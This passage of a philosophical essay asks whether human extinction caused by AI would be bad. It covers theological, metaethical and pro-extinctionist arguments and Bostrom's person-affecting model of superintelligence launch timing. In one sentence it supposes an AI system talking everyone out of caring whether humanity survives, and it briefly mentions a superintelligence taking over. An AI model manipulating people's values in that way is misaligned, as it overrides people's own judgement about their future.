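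Perhaps extinction is different from a car crash, because God has a special plan for humanity. Jesus's sacrifice might seem futile if humanity perished only two thousand years later. After Noah's flood, God promised never again to destroy all life by flood, but that promise doesn't cover AI. Riedener also points to the Book of Revelation, where the nations gather for battle shortly before the earth and the heavens vanish. If God's providence is compatible with all the suffering of the past, it may also be compatible with extinction.

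Even a firm promise that humanity will survive would offer little comfort to people now alive. In the story of the flood, God preserves humanity by saving eight people and drowning everyone else. A believer who is certain that some remnant will survive an AI catastrophe still has nearly as much reason as anyone else to prevent the deaths.

The theologian Dominic Roser suggests that Christians might reasonably give up some control. Riedener finds this unstable, and thinks God's existence should either leave the need for caution unchanged or remove it entirely. But limited trust in God is at least coherent. Suppose a believer thinks there is a 90% chance that God would step in to stop an AI catastrophe. A measure that would otherwise cut the risk from 10% to 9% then cuts it from 1% to 0.9%. The measure is worth a tenth as much, which may still be a great deal.

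Other believers doubt that the end of humanity on Earth would be the end of everything valuable. Many Christians expect God to raise the dead and create a new heaven and a new earth. But if that makes extinction a small loss, it makes any single murder a small loss too, and churches don't teach that. Resurrection also wouldn't help people who were never born. Anyone who counts their absence as a loss, and expects most people to enjoy eternal life, should think extinction even worse than Sagan did, because each of them would miss an eternity of happiness instead of a single lifetime. Someone who expected most people to go to hell might draw the opposite conclusion.

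A believer can also be sure that God will end history one day without thinking that an AI company has the right to decide when. According to a well-known Islamic tradition, Muhammad told his followers that if the Last Hour came while one of them was holding a palm shoot, he should plant it if he could.

### The claim that survival is only a preference without God

Some believers think secular people have no good reason to want humanity to survive. The evangelical theologian Roger Olson argues for this in *Why Should the Human Species Survive?*, a blog post that replies to atheists who base morality on the good of the species. His argument runs roughly like this:

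1. Species die out all the time, and nothing in nature makes that wrong.
2. Humanity's survival therefore matters, beyond mere self-interest, only if humans have some special worth.
3. Only God, or something like God, could give them that worth.
4. Without God, the claim that humanity ought to survive is "a mere assertion".

Olson illustrates the point with two groups from the Nazi period. German doctors and nurses willingly helped kill people they considered unfit to live, while the inhabitants of a French village risked their lives to shelter Jews. He thinks nobody can explain why the villagers' actions were better without appealing to a law higher than any human one. He doesn't deny that atheists can be good people, but he argues that their worldview gives them no objective reason to be.

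The second step is weaker than it looks. A death can be bad without the victim belonging to a special species. Many people think it is bad when a dog suffers, without having to believe that dogs have a unique place in the universe. Olson also allows an exception for self-interest, which leaves room for much of the case for AI safety, because people like Christiano's listeners in Toronto can want to stay alive without a theory of human dignity.

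The Christian writer C. S. Lewis had made a more ambitious version of the argument in his 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". He told his readers to calm down about the bomb, since they were all going to die anyway, many of them unpleasantly. If a bomb was coming, they should be praying, working, teaching and playing tennis when it arrived. To those who feared for civilisation instead, he replied that it was doomed in any case, because the sun and all the other stars will burn out and, if nature is all there is, nothing will be left in the end.

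Lewis thought this left someone who believes only in nature with three options. They can kill themselves, enjoy what pleasures they can, or defy the universe by living by human values that have no place in it. He considered defiance much the best of these, but thought it failed too. If nature is all there is, he argued, human values are a product of the same blind forces as everything else, and nobody can use them to judge nature. Human reasoning would be too, so nobody could trust the science that led to this conclusion. Lewis inferred that people are spirits who come from somewhere beyond nature.

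Lewis's point about the stars doesn't show that an early end is unimportant. As he admitted, people on a ship that is bound to sink someday would still care if the boiler might explode now. An AI catastrophe this decade could deprive humanity of hundreds of millions of years, and that would be a loss even if humanity would have ended eventually anyway.

The point about blind forces faces a different problem. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised a similar argument from one of Lewis's books in a debate in Oxford earlier in 1948. She distinguished irrational causes, such as a prejudice, from non-rational ones, such as events in the brain. A prejudice gives people reason to distrust the belief it produces. Brain events don't, because they also occur when someone reasons well. Anscombe was a Catholic, so she had no wish to defend atheism. Lewis later rewrote the chapter that contained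 the argument. The same distinction applies to values. Evolution may have caused parents to love their children, but this doesn't show that the children aren't worth loving.

Lewis thought that, even if he was right about God, his readers shouldn't put survival first. He wrote that humanity's survival is worth having only if people can secure it by honourable and merciful means, and he suspected that a species determined to survive whatever it took would be more likely to destroy itself. A follower of Lewis could support AI safety but, like a Thomist, would refuse to commit atrocities for its sake.

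### Answering someone who doesn't care

Riedener, who builds his whole case on Aquinas, disagrees with Olson about what follows if there is no God. He thinks people who aren't theists can still believe that they have a proper role to fulfil and that humanity has a special value. Olson would ask what makes these beliefs true. Secular philosophers have answered in several ways, and a good test of each answer is whether it works against someone who doesn't care if humanity survives.

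David Hume thought such a person need not be making a mistake in reasoning. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. An AI developer with a similar preference might want to see what his next system can do, even though he knows it may kill everyone.

Moral realists think he is wrong about a matter of fact. Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them, and Erik Wielenberg argued in *Robust Ethics* (2014) that such truths don't depend on God. In their view, torturing someone for fun would be wrong even if there were no God, just as seven would still be a prime number. If they are right, the villagers acted better than the doctors, and this doesn't depend on a higher lawgiver.

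It is hard to explain how people could know such facts. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched the moral truth. The problem is especially awkward for the belief that human extinction would be bad, because evolution would have made humans want their descendants to survive whether or not that was good. Realists reply that evolution also gave people the ability to reason, which they can use to criticise inherited values, as they have done with tribal hatred.

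A moral realist can reply that the indifferent developer has a reason to stop even though he doesn't feel it. His indifference doesn't remove the reason, just as denying that the Earth is round doesn't make it flat. A bigger gap in the reply is that realism alone doesn't establish which moral claims are true. Realists can disagree about whether it would be bad if humanity died out peacefully, so they still need the arguments about deaths, future lives or the value of humanity.

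Other secular philosophers, including Street herself, accept that value depends on what people care about but deny that this makes it unreal. Nobody thinks that a friendship is worthless because it matters only to the two friends. Bernard Williams thought that humans don't need the universe's approval to favour their own kind. When Olson objects that survival would then be only a personal or communal preference, these philosophers can answer that he assumes what he has to prove by saying "only".

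This reply concedes more to the developer. If he cares about nothing that extinction would destroy, he may have no reason of his own to stop. But few people are like that. He probably wants to go on living, or hopes that someone will remember his work, and Scheffler's thought experiments show how many ordinary concerns depend on other people surviving. If he is the exception, everyone else still has good reason to stop him, and they can do so without persuading him that life is valuable, just as courts can imprison a murderer without persuading him of it.

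This view is harder to defend if nobody cares any more whether humanity survives, perhaps because an AI system has talked everyone out of caring. If value depends on what people care about at the time, extinction would then be no loss. People alive today can reply that they are judging that future by what they care about now, and that they don't want humanity to lose interest in its own survival. Similarly, a parent can hope that a child never becomes addicted to heroin, even though the child would want the drug once addicted.

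The remaining reply is to put Olson's question to the theist and ask why God's regard should give humans any worth. The problem goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. If God values humans because they are worth valuing, they have that worth already, and an atheist can recognise it too. If they have worth only because God values them, their worth still depends on somebody's concern, and God could have valued beetles instead.

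Many theists reject both options. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), the philosopher Robert Adams argued that God is the standard of goodness and that other things are good to the extent that they resemble him. This fits the idea that humans bear God's image, and it explains why beetles wouldn't be as good. But an atheist can still ask why resembling God is good, and at some point the theist has to answer that it simply is. Wielenberg points out that secular realists also rely on a claim they don't explain further. They stop one step earlier, at the claim that people matter.

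This shows that adding God doesn't remove the need for an unexplained starting point, though it doesn't prove that secular values are objective. Adding God also doesn't help with the indifferent developer, who could believe every word of the Bible and still not care what God wants. The fear of hell might stop him, but that would be self-interest, which Olson thought was not enough. A developer who expects his own system to kill him already has a self-interested reason to stop.

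## The view that it would be better if humanity came to an end

Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans, because life harms the people who live it, because it contains suffering that no happiness can make up for, or because of what humans do to animals. A developer who doesn't care whether humanity survives offers no such argument, and so gives nobody else a reason to stop caring.

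The strongest case for this view rests on compassion. Sagan estimated that another 500 trillion people could live. If they do, and one in 10,000 of them has a life of unbearable suffering, there will be 50 billion such lives, about six times the number of people now alive. If humanity peacefully stopped having children, nobody would have to live those lives. Happy people wouldn't be born either, but they wouldn't exist to miss their happiness.

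### Benatar's table

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, defends the best-known argument for this view, which comes from his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He compares what happens if a person exists with what happens if that person never exists:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| **Pleasure** | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

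Benatar uses "good" in the right-hand column to mean better than the pain on the left, and "not bad" to mean no worse than the pleasure on the left, since nobody is there to miss it. Never existing is therefore better in terms of pain and no worse in terms of pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even for a child who would have a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain.

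He supports the table with four judgements that he thinks most people share:

- People have a duty not to create miserable children, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having one for its sake.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, that they created someone who suffers. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, that they didn't create it.
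- People are rightly sad about suffering in distant countries, but they don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

Someone can accept all four judgements without accepting the table. The judgement about duties, in particular, doesn't imply that an ordinary happy life harms the person who lives it.

*Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (Bradley 2010) makes what is probably the most serious objection. If pleasure is good and its absence is neither good nor bad, then pleasure is better than its absence, because that is part of what "good" means. Existing then has an advantage as well as a disadvantage, and a life is worth starting if the good in it outweighs the bad.

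Benatar replies that pleasure is good for beings who exist, but that it isn't good that beings exist who feel it. He imagines creatures called shmersons, who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. There are no shmersons, and it seems bizarre to say that the world is worse without their pleasure.

The example is good, but it doesn't justify the table. As Bradley points out, if an absent pleasure has no value because it isn't the state of any person, the same is true of an absent pain. Benatar has to count the interests of someone who never exists when he considers pain and disregard them when he considers pleasure. His four judgements are meant to justify this, but people might make them only because they think avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits. Benatar answers that this priority would also lead to his conclusion, given how much harm life contains.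 Whether it does depends on how strong the priority is and how bad lives are, which the table was supposed to make irrelevant.

Mogensen finds a further problem that remains even if everything in the table is right. Mogensen compares two lives that the same person could have, each with two stages. The gentle life has a mild pleasure worth 1 at each stage. The mixed life has a joy worth 5 and then a pain worth −1. Benatar accepts that a life with no pain at all, like the gentle one, is no worse than never existing. The mixed life seems better than the gentle one, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth going through some pain for the sake of greater happiness.

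### Whether most lives are bad

Older pessimists based their case on what life is like. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that people suffer while they want something, feel brief relief when they get it, and are soon bored. He asked anyone who believed pleasure outweighs pain to compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten. He wished, in a remark Mogensen quotes, that the sun had produced as little life on Earth as on the moon. Schopenhauer opposed suicide and recommended a life of self-denial, including chastity, and he accepted that humanity would die out if everyone followed this advice.

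Eduard von Hartmann, writing a generation later, thought that humanity had passed through three illusions: that people can be happy in this life, that they will be happy in heaven, and that progress will make their descendants happy. But he saw no point in humanity alone dying out, because the unconscious force he believed lay behind the world would only produce something similar again. He wanted people to promote civilisation until they were powerful enough to act together to end all existence, so a follower of his would have to want humanity to survive for now.

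Schopenhauer's psychology is the weak point of his argument. Some pleasures do relieve a want, but someone who unexpectedly hears a tune may enjoy it without having wanted anything. Most people also say they are happy. In an international survey cited by Mogensen, about 84% described themselves as very or quite happy.

Benatar doesn't trust people when they say their lives are good. He cites evidence that people remember good experiences more easily than bad ones, get used to misfortune, and judge their lives against other people's, and so overlook harms everyone suffers. He also points out that more than 116 million Americans have had pain lasting weeks or years.

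These biases probably make people exaggerate how good their lives are, but Benatar needs the biases to be so large that most lives that seem good are actually bad. Getting used to misfortune may also be a real recovery. If a man loses a leg and enjoys his life again two years later, he isn't necessarily mistaken about how good it is.

Benatar adds that parents play Russian roulette with their children's lives, since any child might suffer terribly. But parents also take risks with children who already exist, such as by driving them to the beach, and most people think this is fine because the benefits outweigh the danger. To treat having a child differently, Benatar has to say that the benefits of being alive don't count in the same way, so this argument depends on the one in his table.

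### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Someone can think that most lives are good and still want humanity to end for the sake of those who suffer most. Karl Popper wrote that pleasure can't outweigh pain and that the aim should be as little avoidable suffering as possible. In 1958 the philosopher Ninian Smart replied that, on this view, anyone with a weapon that could kill everybody instantly and painlessly ought to use it. Mogensen notes that Popper later rejected this reading and that few philosophers now take the view seriously.

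Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, considers a narrower claim about extreme agony. He imagines a choice between immediate extinction and an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as much happiness as you like. He thinks it reasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for that hour. People may disagree only because they can't imagine such pain, or even remember it. The writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour, said during a remission that her pains had vanished so completely she couldn't recall them.

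Crisp then asks whether someone who could deflect an asteroid should let it destroy all life on Earth. He concludes only that extinction might be good, and that philosophers should give the question much more attention.

If no amount of good can outweigh an hour of torture, then a future with trillions of flourishing people and a single torture victim is worse than an empty planet. Few people can accept this. It is also hard to say where agony ends and less serious pain begins. Two years of agony seem worse than one year of agony that is very slightly more intense. If we repeat this step many times, each time lowering the intensity and lengthening the duration, we reach a barely noticeable headache that lasts for an enormous time. Crisp suggests that some people would choose the headache, however long it lasted, over a year of agony. They have to believe that at some point a tiny reduction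 in intensity matters more than any increase in duration.

Knutsson (2022) takes the more moderate view that extinction would be less bad than continued existence. His main concern is for those who are or would be very badly off. From this he concludes, among other things, that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing brutal violence. But concern for the worst off doesn't by itself show that extinction would be less bad, unless that concern is absolute. Someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness should still want humanity to survive if the future will contain more than ten times as much happiness as suffering.

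### Harm to animals

In a 2018 essay that Gulf News reprinted as *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May suggests that the end of humanity would be a tragedy but might still make the world better. The world would lose art, science and the human capacity for wonder, but humans are also heating the planet, taking over animal habitats, and breeding millions of animals for lives of misery on factory farms.

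May asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to preserve the works of Shakespeare, and answers that even one would be too many. Similarly, he thinks that if a terrorist planted a bomb in the Louvre, rescuers should save the visitors rather than the paintings. Since he thinks art can't justify the death of one person, he doubts that it can justify the suffering of so many animals, unless animals matter enormously less than people.

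May weighs animal suffering against art and science, but leaves out the friendships, love and everyday happiness of billions of people, which are most of what is good about human life. His examples are also about whom to save, and someone who would never sacrifice a person for Shakespeare's plays may still refuse to give up humanity's future for the sake of chickens.

He may also be wrong about the future of farming. People could abolish factory farms without going extinct, and nobody can be confident that factory farming will last for millions of years. The harm is also hard to measure. American farms produced nearly nine billion meat chickens in 2007, and many people think that these birds have terrible lives. Mogensen cites two agricultural economists, Norwood and Lusk, who disagree because the birds have plenty of food and only about 5% die before slaughter.

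It is even less clear whether humans are bad for wild animals. The numbers of wild land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over about forty years. This is a great loss if most wild animals have good lives, but it has prevented a great deal of suffering if their lives are mostly hunger, cold and early death. Human extinction wouldn't end suffering in nature, which could continue for another billion years or more until the Sun boils away the oceans, and as far as anyone knows, only humans could ever reduce it.

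### Why most of them would still oppose extinction by AI

Nearly all pro-extinctionists reject killing. In his 2006 book, Benatar distinguished between humanity dying out because people stop having children and humanity being killed off. He thinks existing people have an interest in staying alive, so killing them would add a serious harm. May says that asking living people to end their lives would cause great suffering to those with much to lose, whereas people who are never born have no lives to give up. Knutsson excludes killing and forced sterilisation from the acts he defends.

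One exception is a website, mentioned by Knutsson, that calls on activists to infiltrate and sabotage programmes for deflecting asteroids. But commenters on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, an online list, point out that the researchers best known for focusing on suffering don't support causing extinction.

Like equivalence theorists, most of these people should therefore oppose an AI system that might kill everyone, because more than eight billion people who want to live would die. They also have their own reason to oppose it, which is that a superintelligence that took over might keep some people alive in misery or create huge numbers of suffering digital minds, rather than bring the peaceful end to suffering they hope for.

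They would still disagree with longtermists about how much to give up for safety. Suppose a new technology could prevent much illness but carried a small risk of extinction. Someone like Knutsson would count the deaths of living people against it, but not the loss of the future, and so might accept it when Bostrom would refuse.

### Whether the future will contain more good than bad

Anyone who wants humanity to survive for the sake of future people has to expect those people's lives to be good on balance. At the end of *On What Matters*, Parfit hoped that later generations might create a world that would give everyone, including some of those who had suffered most, reason to be glad that the universe exists. He didn't think this would justify past suffering.

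Mogensen points out that whether all of history has been worth it is a separate question from whether it should continue. Nothing people do now can change the suffering of past centuries, so the value of survival depends only on the future. He also notes that Ord, like Parfit, writes about what humanity could achieve. A pessimist can agree that humanity has enormous potential and still expect people to waste it.

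Even with a reliable forecast, the answer would depend on how to compare very different lives. On one theory, an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold. If the threshold is 10, a life with a wellbeing of 5 makes the world worse by 5, even though the person is glad to be alive. Most wild animals would probably fall below such a threshold, and Mogensen concludes that humanity's destruction of wildlife would then count for little against humanity. On another theory, goods such as autonomy and artistic creation are so valuable that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Someone who accepts this theory could think that the best human lives outweigh the suffering of any number of chickens, if the chickens' lives are only slightly bad.

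Simple numbers show how much depends on the worst futures. Suppose that humanity survives, that a good future would be worth 100, and that extinction would be worth zero. There is a probability p that the future is terrible instead, with a value of −B. The expected value of survival is then

(1 − p) × 100 − p × B

Here are the results for different values of p and B:

| Probability of a terrible future | As bad as a good future is good (B = 100) | Ten times as bad (B = 1,000) | A hundred times as bad (B = 10,000) |
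|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 98 | 89 | −1 |
| **10%** | 80 | −10 | −910 |
| **50%** | 0 | −450 | −4,950 |

If a terrible future would be as bad as a good future would be good, survival is worth having only if the good future is more likely. If the terrible future would be ten times as bad as that, a probability of just over 9% is enough to make survival a bad bet, and if it would be a hundred times as bad, just under 1% is enough. Two people can therefore agree on how likely each future is and still disagree about survival, because one of them gives suffering more weight.

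History gives mixed evidence about these probabilities. Human wellbeing has risen a great deal over the past few centuries, while farm animals have become far more numerous and worse off. One reason for hope is that people usually try to make themselves and those they love happy, and few want misery for its own sake. But factory farms make chickens suffer even though that isn't their purpose, and a future economy could treat conscious machines the same way because it was cheap.

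In the *Better Futures* essays (2025), William MacAskill argues that people who care about the long term have focused too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good its future will be. He and Fin Moorhouse suggest that a really good future is a narrow target, because one serious moral mistake could lose most of its value. Many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. A rich and peaceful civilisation might likewise be wrong about animals, digital minds or how to use the resources of space, and never find out.

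The calculation from these essays in which survivors achieve a tenth of the best feasible value can be extended to worse futures. Suppose the risk of extinction is still 20%, but the average future if humanity survives is slightly worse than nothing, at −10% of the value of the best one. Eliminating the risk of extinction would then do harm equal to 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible would do good equal to 88% of that value (0.8 × 1.1), which is more than in the original calculation. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree on work that makes the future better, such as preventing a dictator from using AI to take permanent control.

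The best reason to put survival first anyway is that extinction is irreversible. If humanity survives with bad values, later generations may correct them. MacAskill replies that advanced AI could make some institutions and values permanent within decades, so there may not be time to correct them.

### Pettigrew's argument from caution

Survival is a gamble even if the future is good on average, and cautious people often turn down such gambles. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that a utilitarian who is only moderately averse to risk should prefer extinction.

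He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best. In his main example, the person weights each improvement over the worst outcome by the probability of doing at least that well, raised to the power of 1.5. Suppose a birdwatcher has a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species on a trip and a 50% chance of seeing none. Since 0.5 to the power of 1.5 is about 0.35, she values this trip about as highly as one on which she is sure to see 35.

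Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures. He measures their value in years of extremely happy human life, and his probabilities are only illustrative. The last column shows how much weight each future gets from someone as cautious as the birdwatcher:

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A billion happy years** | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| **Middling** | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
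| **Extinction within a century** | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| **A billion miserable years** | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Weighted by probability alone, the happy future adds 10¹⁴ and the miserable one subtracts 10¹², so survival has a large positive expected value. With the cautious weights, the happy future adds about 3 × 10¹¹ and the miserable one subtracts 1.5 × 10¹². The miserable future now outweighs the happy one by nearly five to one, although it is a hundred times less likely. This person should therefore choose a charity that works towards a quiet end for humanity over one that lowers the risk of extinction.

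Pettigrew thinks the conclusion may apply even to people who don't mind risk. He describes eight mountaineers roped together below a dangerous slope. Their leader can't consult the others, but she knows five would go on and three would rather turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because when a decision could seriously harm other people, the preferences of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Many future people will be cautious, so anyone making decisions for them should be cautious too. He doesn't tell longtermists to work for extinction. He expects many readers to reject the utilitarian premises instead, and takes no side himself.

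For someone with this degree of caution, the result reverses if the chance of a miserable future is 1 in 25 million rather than his 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of a thousand.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the mountaineering example supports a general rule. A simpler explanation is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also show that Pettigrew's rule can give impossible advice when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now or a different child later. The first might be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be fairly happy, and would grow up to love risk. Under Pettigrew's rule, either choice would be wrong. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude to risk favours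 having waited, and if she waits, the later child's attitude favours having taken the gamble.

Mogensen objects that extinction is risky too. If AI destroyed humanity, something with unfamiliar values might control this part of the universe, and it might create more suffering than humans would. There may also be so much life on other planets, good or bad, that the total value of the universe is extremely uncertain whatever happens on Earth. Extinction then doesn't guarantee a tolerable outcome, so a cautious person has less reason to prefer it. With admittedly crude assumptions about life elsewhere, Mogensen finds that even an extremely cautious person would want humanity to survive. It is strange for the decision to depend on life on other planets, and we may learn more from this about Buchak's theory than about extinction.

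The most practical reply is that someone who fears a miserable future should work directly to prevent it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that, however cautious you are, it is better to turn a possible tyranny into a decent society than into an empty planet. Trying to bring about extinction could also make misery more likely. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that persuasion won't work, since everyone would have to agree and nobody could have a child by accident. That leaves methods such as war, engineered diseases or a reckless race to build advanced AI. Any of these might fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors in the kind of future a cautious person most wants to avoid.

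## How much AI risk is acceptable if only living people count

A reckless race to build superintelligence might kill everyone alive, but almost everyone alive will die within a century if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, someone who cares only about living people has to weigh the lives it might save against the risk that it kills everyone.

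In 2003 Bostrom argued that the number of possible future lives makes safety far more important than speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he leaves future lives out and asks when launching a superintelligence would be best for people now alive. His answer is very different. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, but he thinks it is more like risky surgery for heart disease that would otherwise be fatal.

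### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence ended ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

Let x be the probability that launching a superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching now gives living people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

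(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as x is below about 97%. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still give each person 140 years on average.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better for living people if

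x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here are the highest risks that pass this test:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,400 years** | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| **60 years** | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row is for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because it can't stop ageing. The threshold is much lower, at one in three, but that is still an enormous risk of killing everyone.

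Both rows assume that a superintelligence that doesn't kill people will certainly deliver the longer lives. Suppose instead that it has only a 10% chance of ending ageing and making the treatments available to everybody, and that otherwise nothing changes. A successful launch is then worth 176 years on average (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40), and the threshold falls to 77%. Doubts about the benefits therefore lower the threshold, but only very strong doubts would bring it down to a few percent.

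### How long it is worth waiting

Few people think the only options are launching today and never launching. If researchers can make the system safer, waiting may be better for living people, even though some of them will die in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is now 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived the launch, which is a loss of two points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so there is little reason to wait. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year gains five points and loses only about 1.25, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

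In Bostrom's model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (If research removes a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) When g is 10%, this comes to about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, people should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far, and then launch. These are the best delays for other starting risks and rates of progress:

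| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research can both favour an early launch. If the research achieves almost nothing, people gain little by waiting, and if it works quickly, they don't need to wait long. With no progress at all, launching at once is best even at a risk of 95%.

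Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. He first supposes that people care 3% less about each successive year. An expected 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. He next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which makes waiting worse. Finally, he accounts for how most people value an extra ten years more if they would otherwise live for 30 years than if they would otherwise live for 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

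Here is how each step changes the best delay when research removes 10% of the risk a year:

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic model** | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **With 3% discounting** | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| **And life twice as good** | None | 6.7 years |
| **And extra years worth less and less** | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

An even better life after the launch would change the delay less than one might expect, because people with more to look forward to also want to be surer of getting it. With the same discounting and rate of progress, launching at once is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life would become.

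In a further model, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. He assumes they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the system existed today and carried a 50% risk, the best pause for living people would be about 16 months, and the risk at launch would still be about 26%. If the system were ten years away and carried a 20% risk, they would do best to bring the launch forward by almost nine years, to reach the period of fast safety research sooner. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this strategy of developing the system quickly and then being willing to pause before launch.

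The advice depends on guesses about rates of progress. It also assumes that developers would stop when they reached the dangerous stage. Bostrom knows that they might not, and says that competing developers are only a few months apart. But he also says that a pause could backfire by pushing the work towards less careful developers or secret military programmes, or by turning into a permanent ban.

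### What Bostrom does and doesn't conclude

This analysis is not Bostrom's overall verdict on when to launch superintelligence. He considers only the interests of existing people, and sets aside the moral status of digital minds and other questions he considers important but harder to handle. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that deciding which timing is best all things considered would require taking other important factors into account. Replying to critics there, he said that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view.

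The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this limitation "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom disown reckless advice, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later. It would be wrong to quote the 97% as the risk Bostrom thinks the world should take. But Bostrom also writes, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. The analogy holds only if all that matters is how long and how well living people live, because a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from existing.

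### Adding a value for humanity's survival

A small extension of Bostrom's simplest model, which is not in his paper, shows how much depends on leaving future generations out. Suppose that humanity's continuation is worth a further W years of life for each person now alive. W could stand for the value of future people's lives, or for how much living people themselves care that humanity goes on. Assume that humanity gets this value only if it survives, and that without AI it would certainly survive. Launching now is then better than never launching if

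(1 − x) × (1,400 + W) > 40 + W

which means that

x < 1 − (40 + W)/(1,400 + W)

If W is zero, the threshold is Bostrom's 97%. It falls quickly as W grows, because launching puts at risk the W that people would keep if they never launched.

Other dangers raise the threshold again if a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from them. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7% this century from everything except AI. If superintelligence would remove that risk, never launching secures only 93% of W on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − (40 + 0.93W)/(1,400 + W). The table gives both versions:

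| Value of humanity's survival (W, in years per living person) | Highest acceptable risk if humanity is otherwise safe | If safe AI would remove a 7% risk from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 97% | 97% |
| **1,400** | 49% | 52% |
| **14,000** | 8.8% | 15% |
| **140,000** | 1% | 7.9% |
| **6.25 million** | 0.02% | 7% |

The last row uses Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, or 62,500 lives of 100 years for each person now alive. Someone who accepts it and expects humanity to survive without AI should refuse any risk above about 1 in 4,600.

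In the right-hand column, the threshold never drops below 7%, however large W is, because a launch with less than a 7% chance of killing everyone would make humanity more likely to survive. If superintelligence offered no protection from other dangers, the thresholds would stay close to those in the middle column. If humanity were doomed without it, almost any chance of success would be worth taking, and the threshold would again be at least 97%.

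Giving humanity's survival a modest value makes little difference. If it is worth ten billion lives, and each life counts for the 40 years that the average person now has left, W is only 50 and the highest acceptable risk is still 94%. To reject Bostrom's gamble because humanity is valuable in itself, people have to give its survival a value that is large compared with 1,400 years of life for everyone alive.

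All these thresholds compare launching now with never launching. Someone with a large W who can wait for a safer system usually should. With a year's delay, 2.5% of living people lose their chance of a very long life, but if the other dangers total 7% over a century, the extra risk to humanity is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

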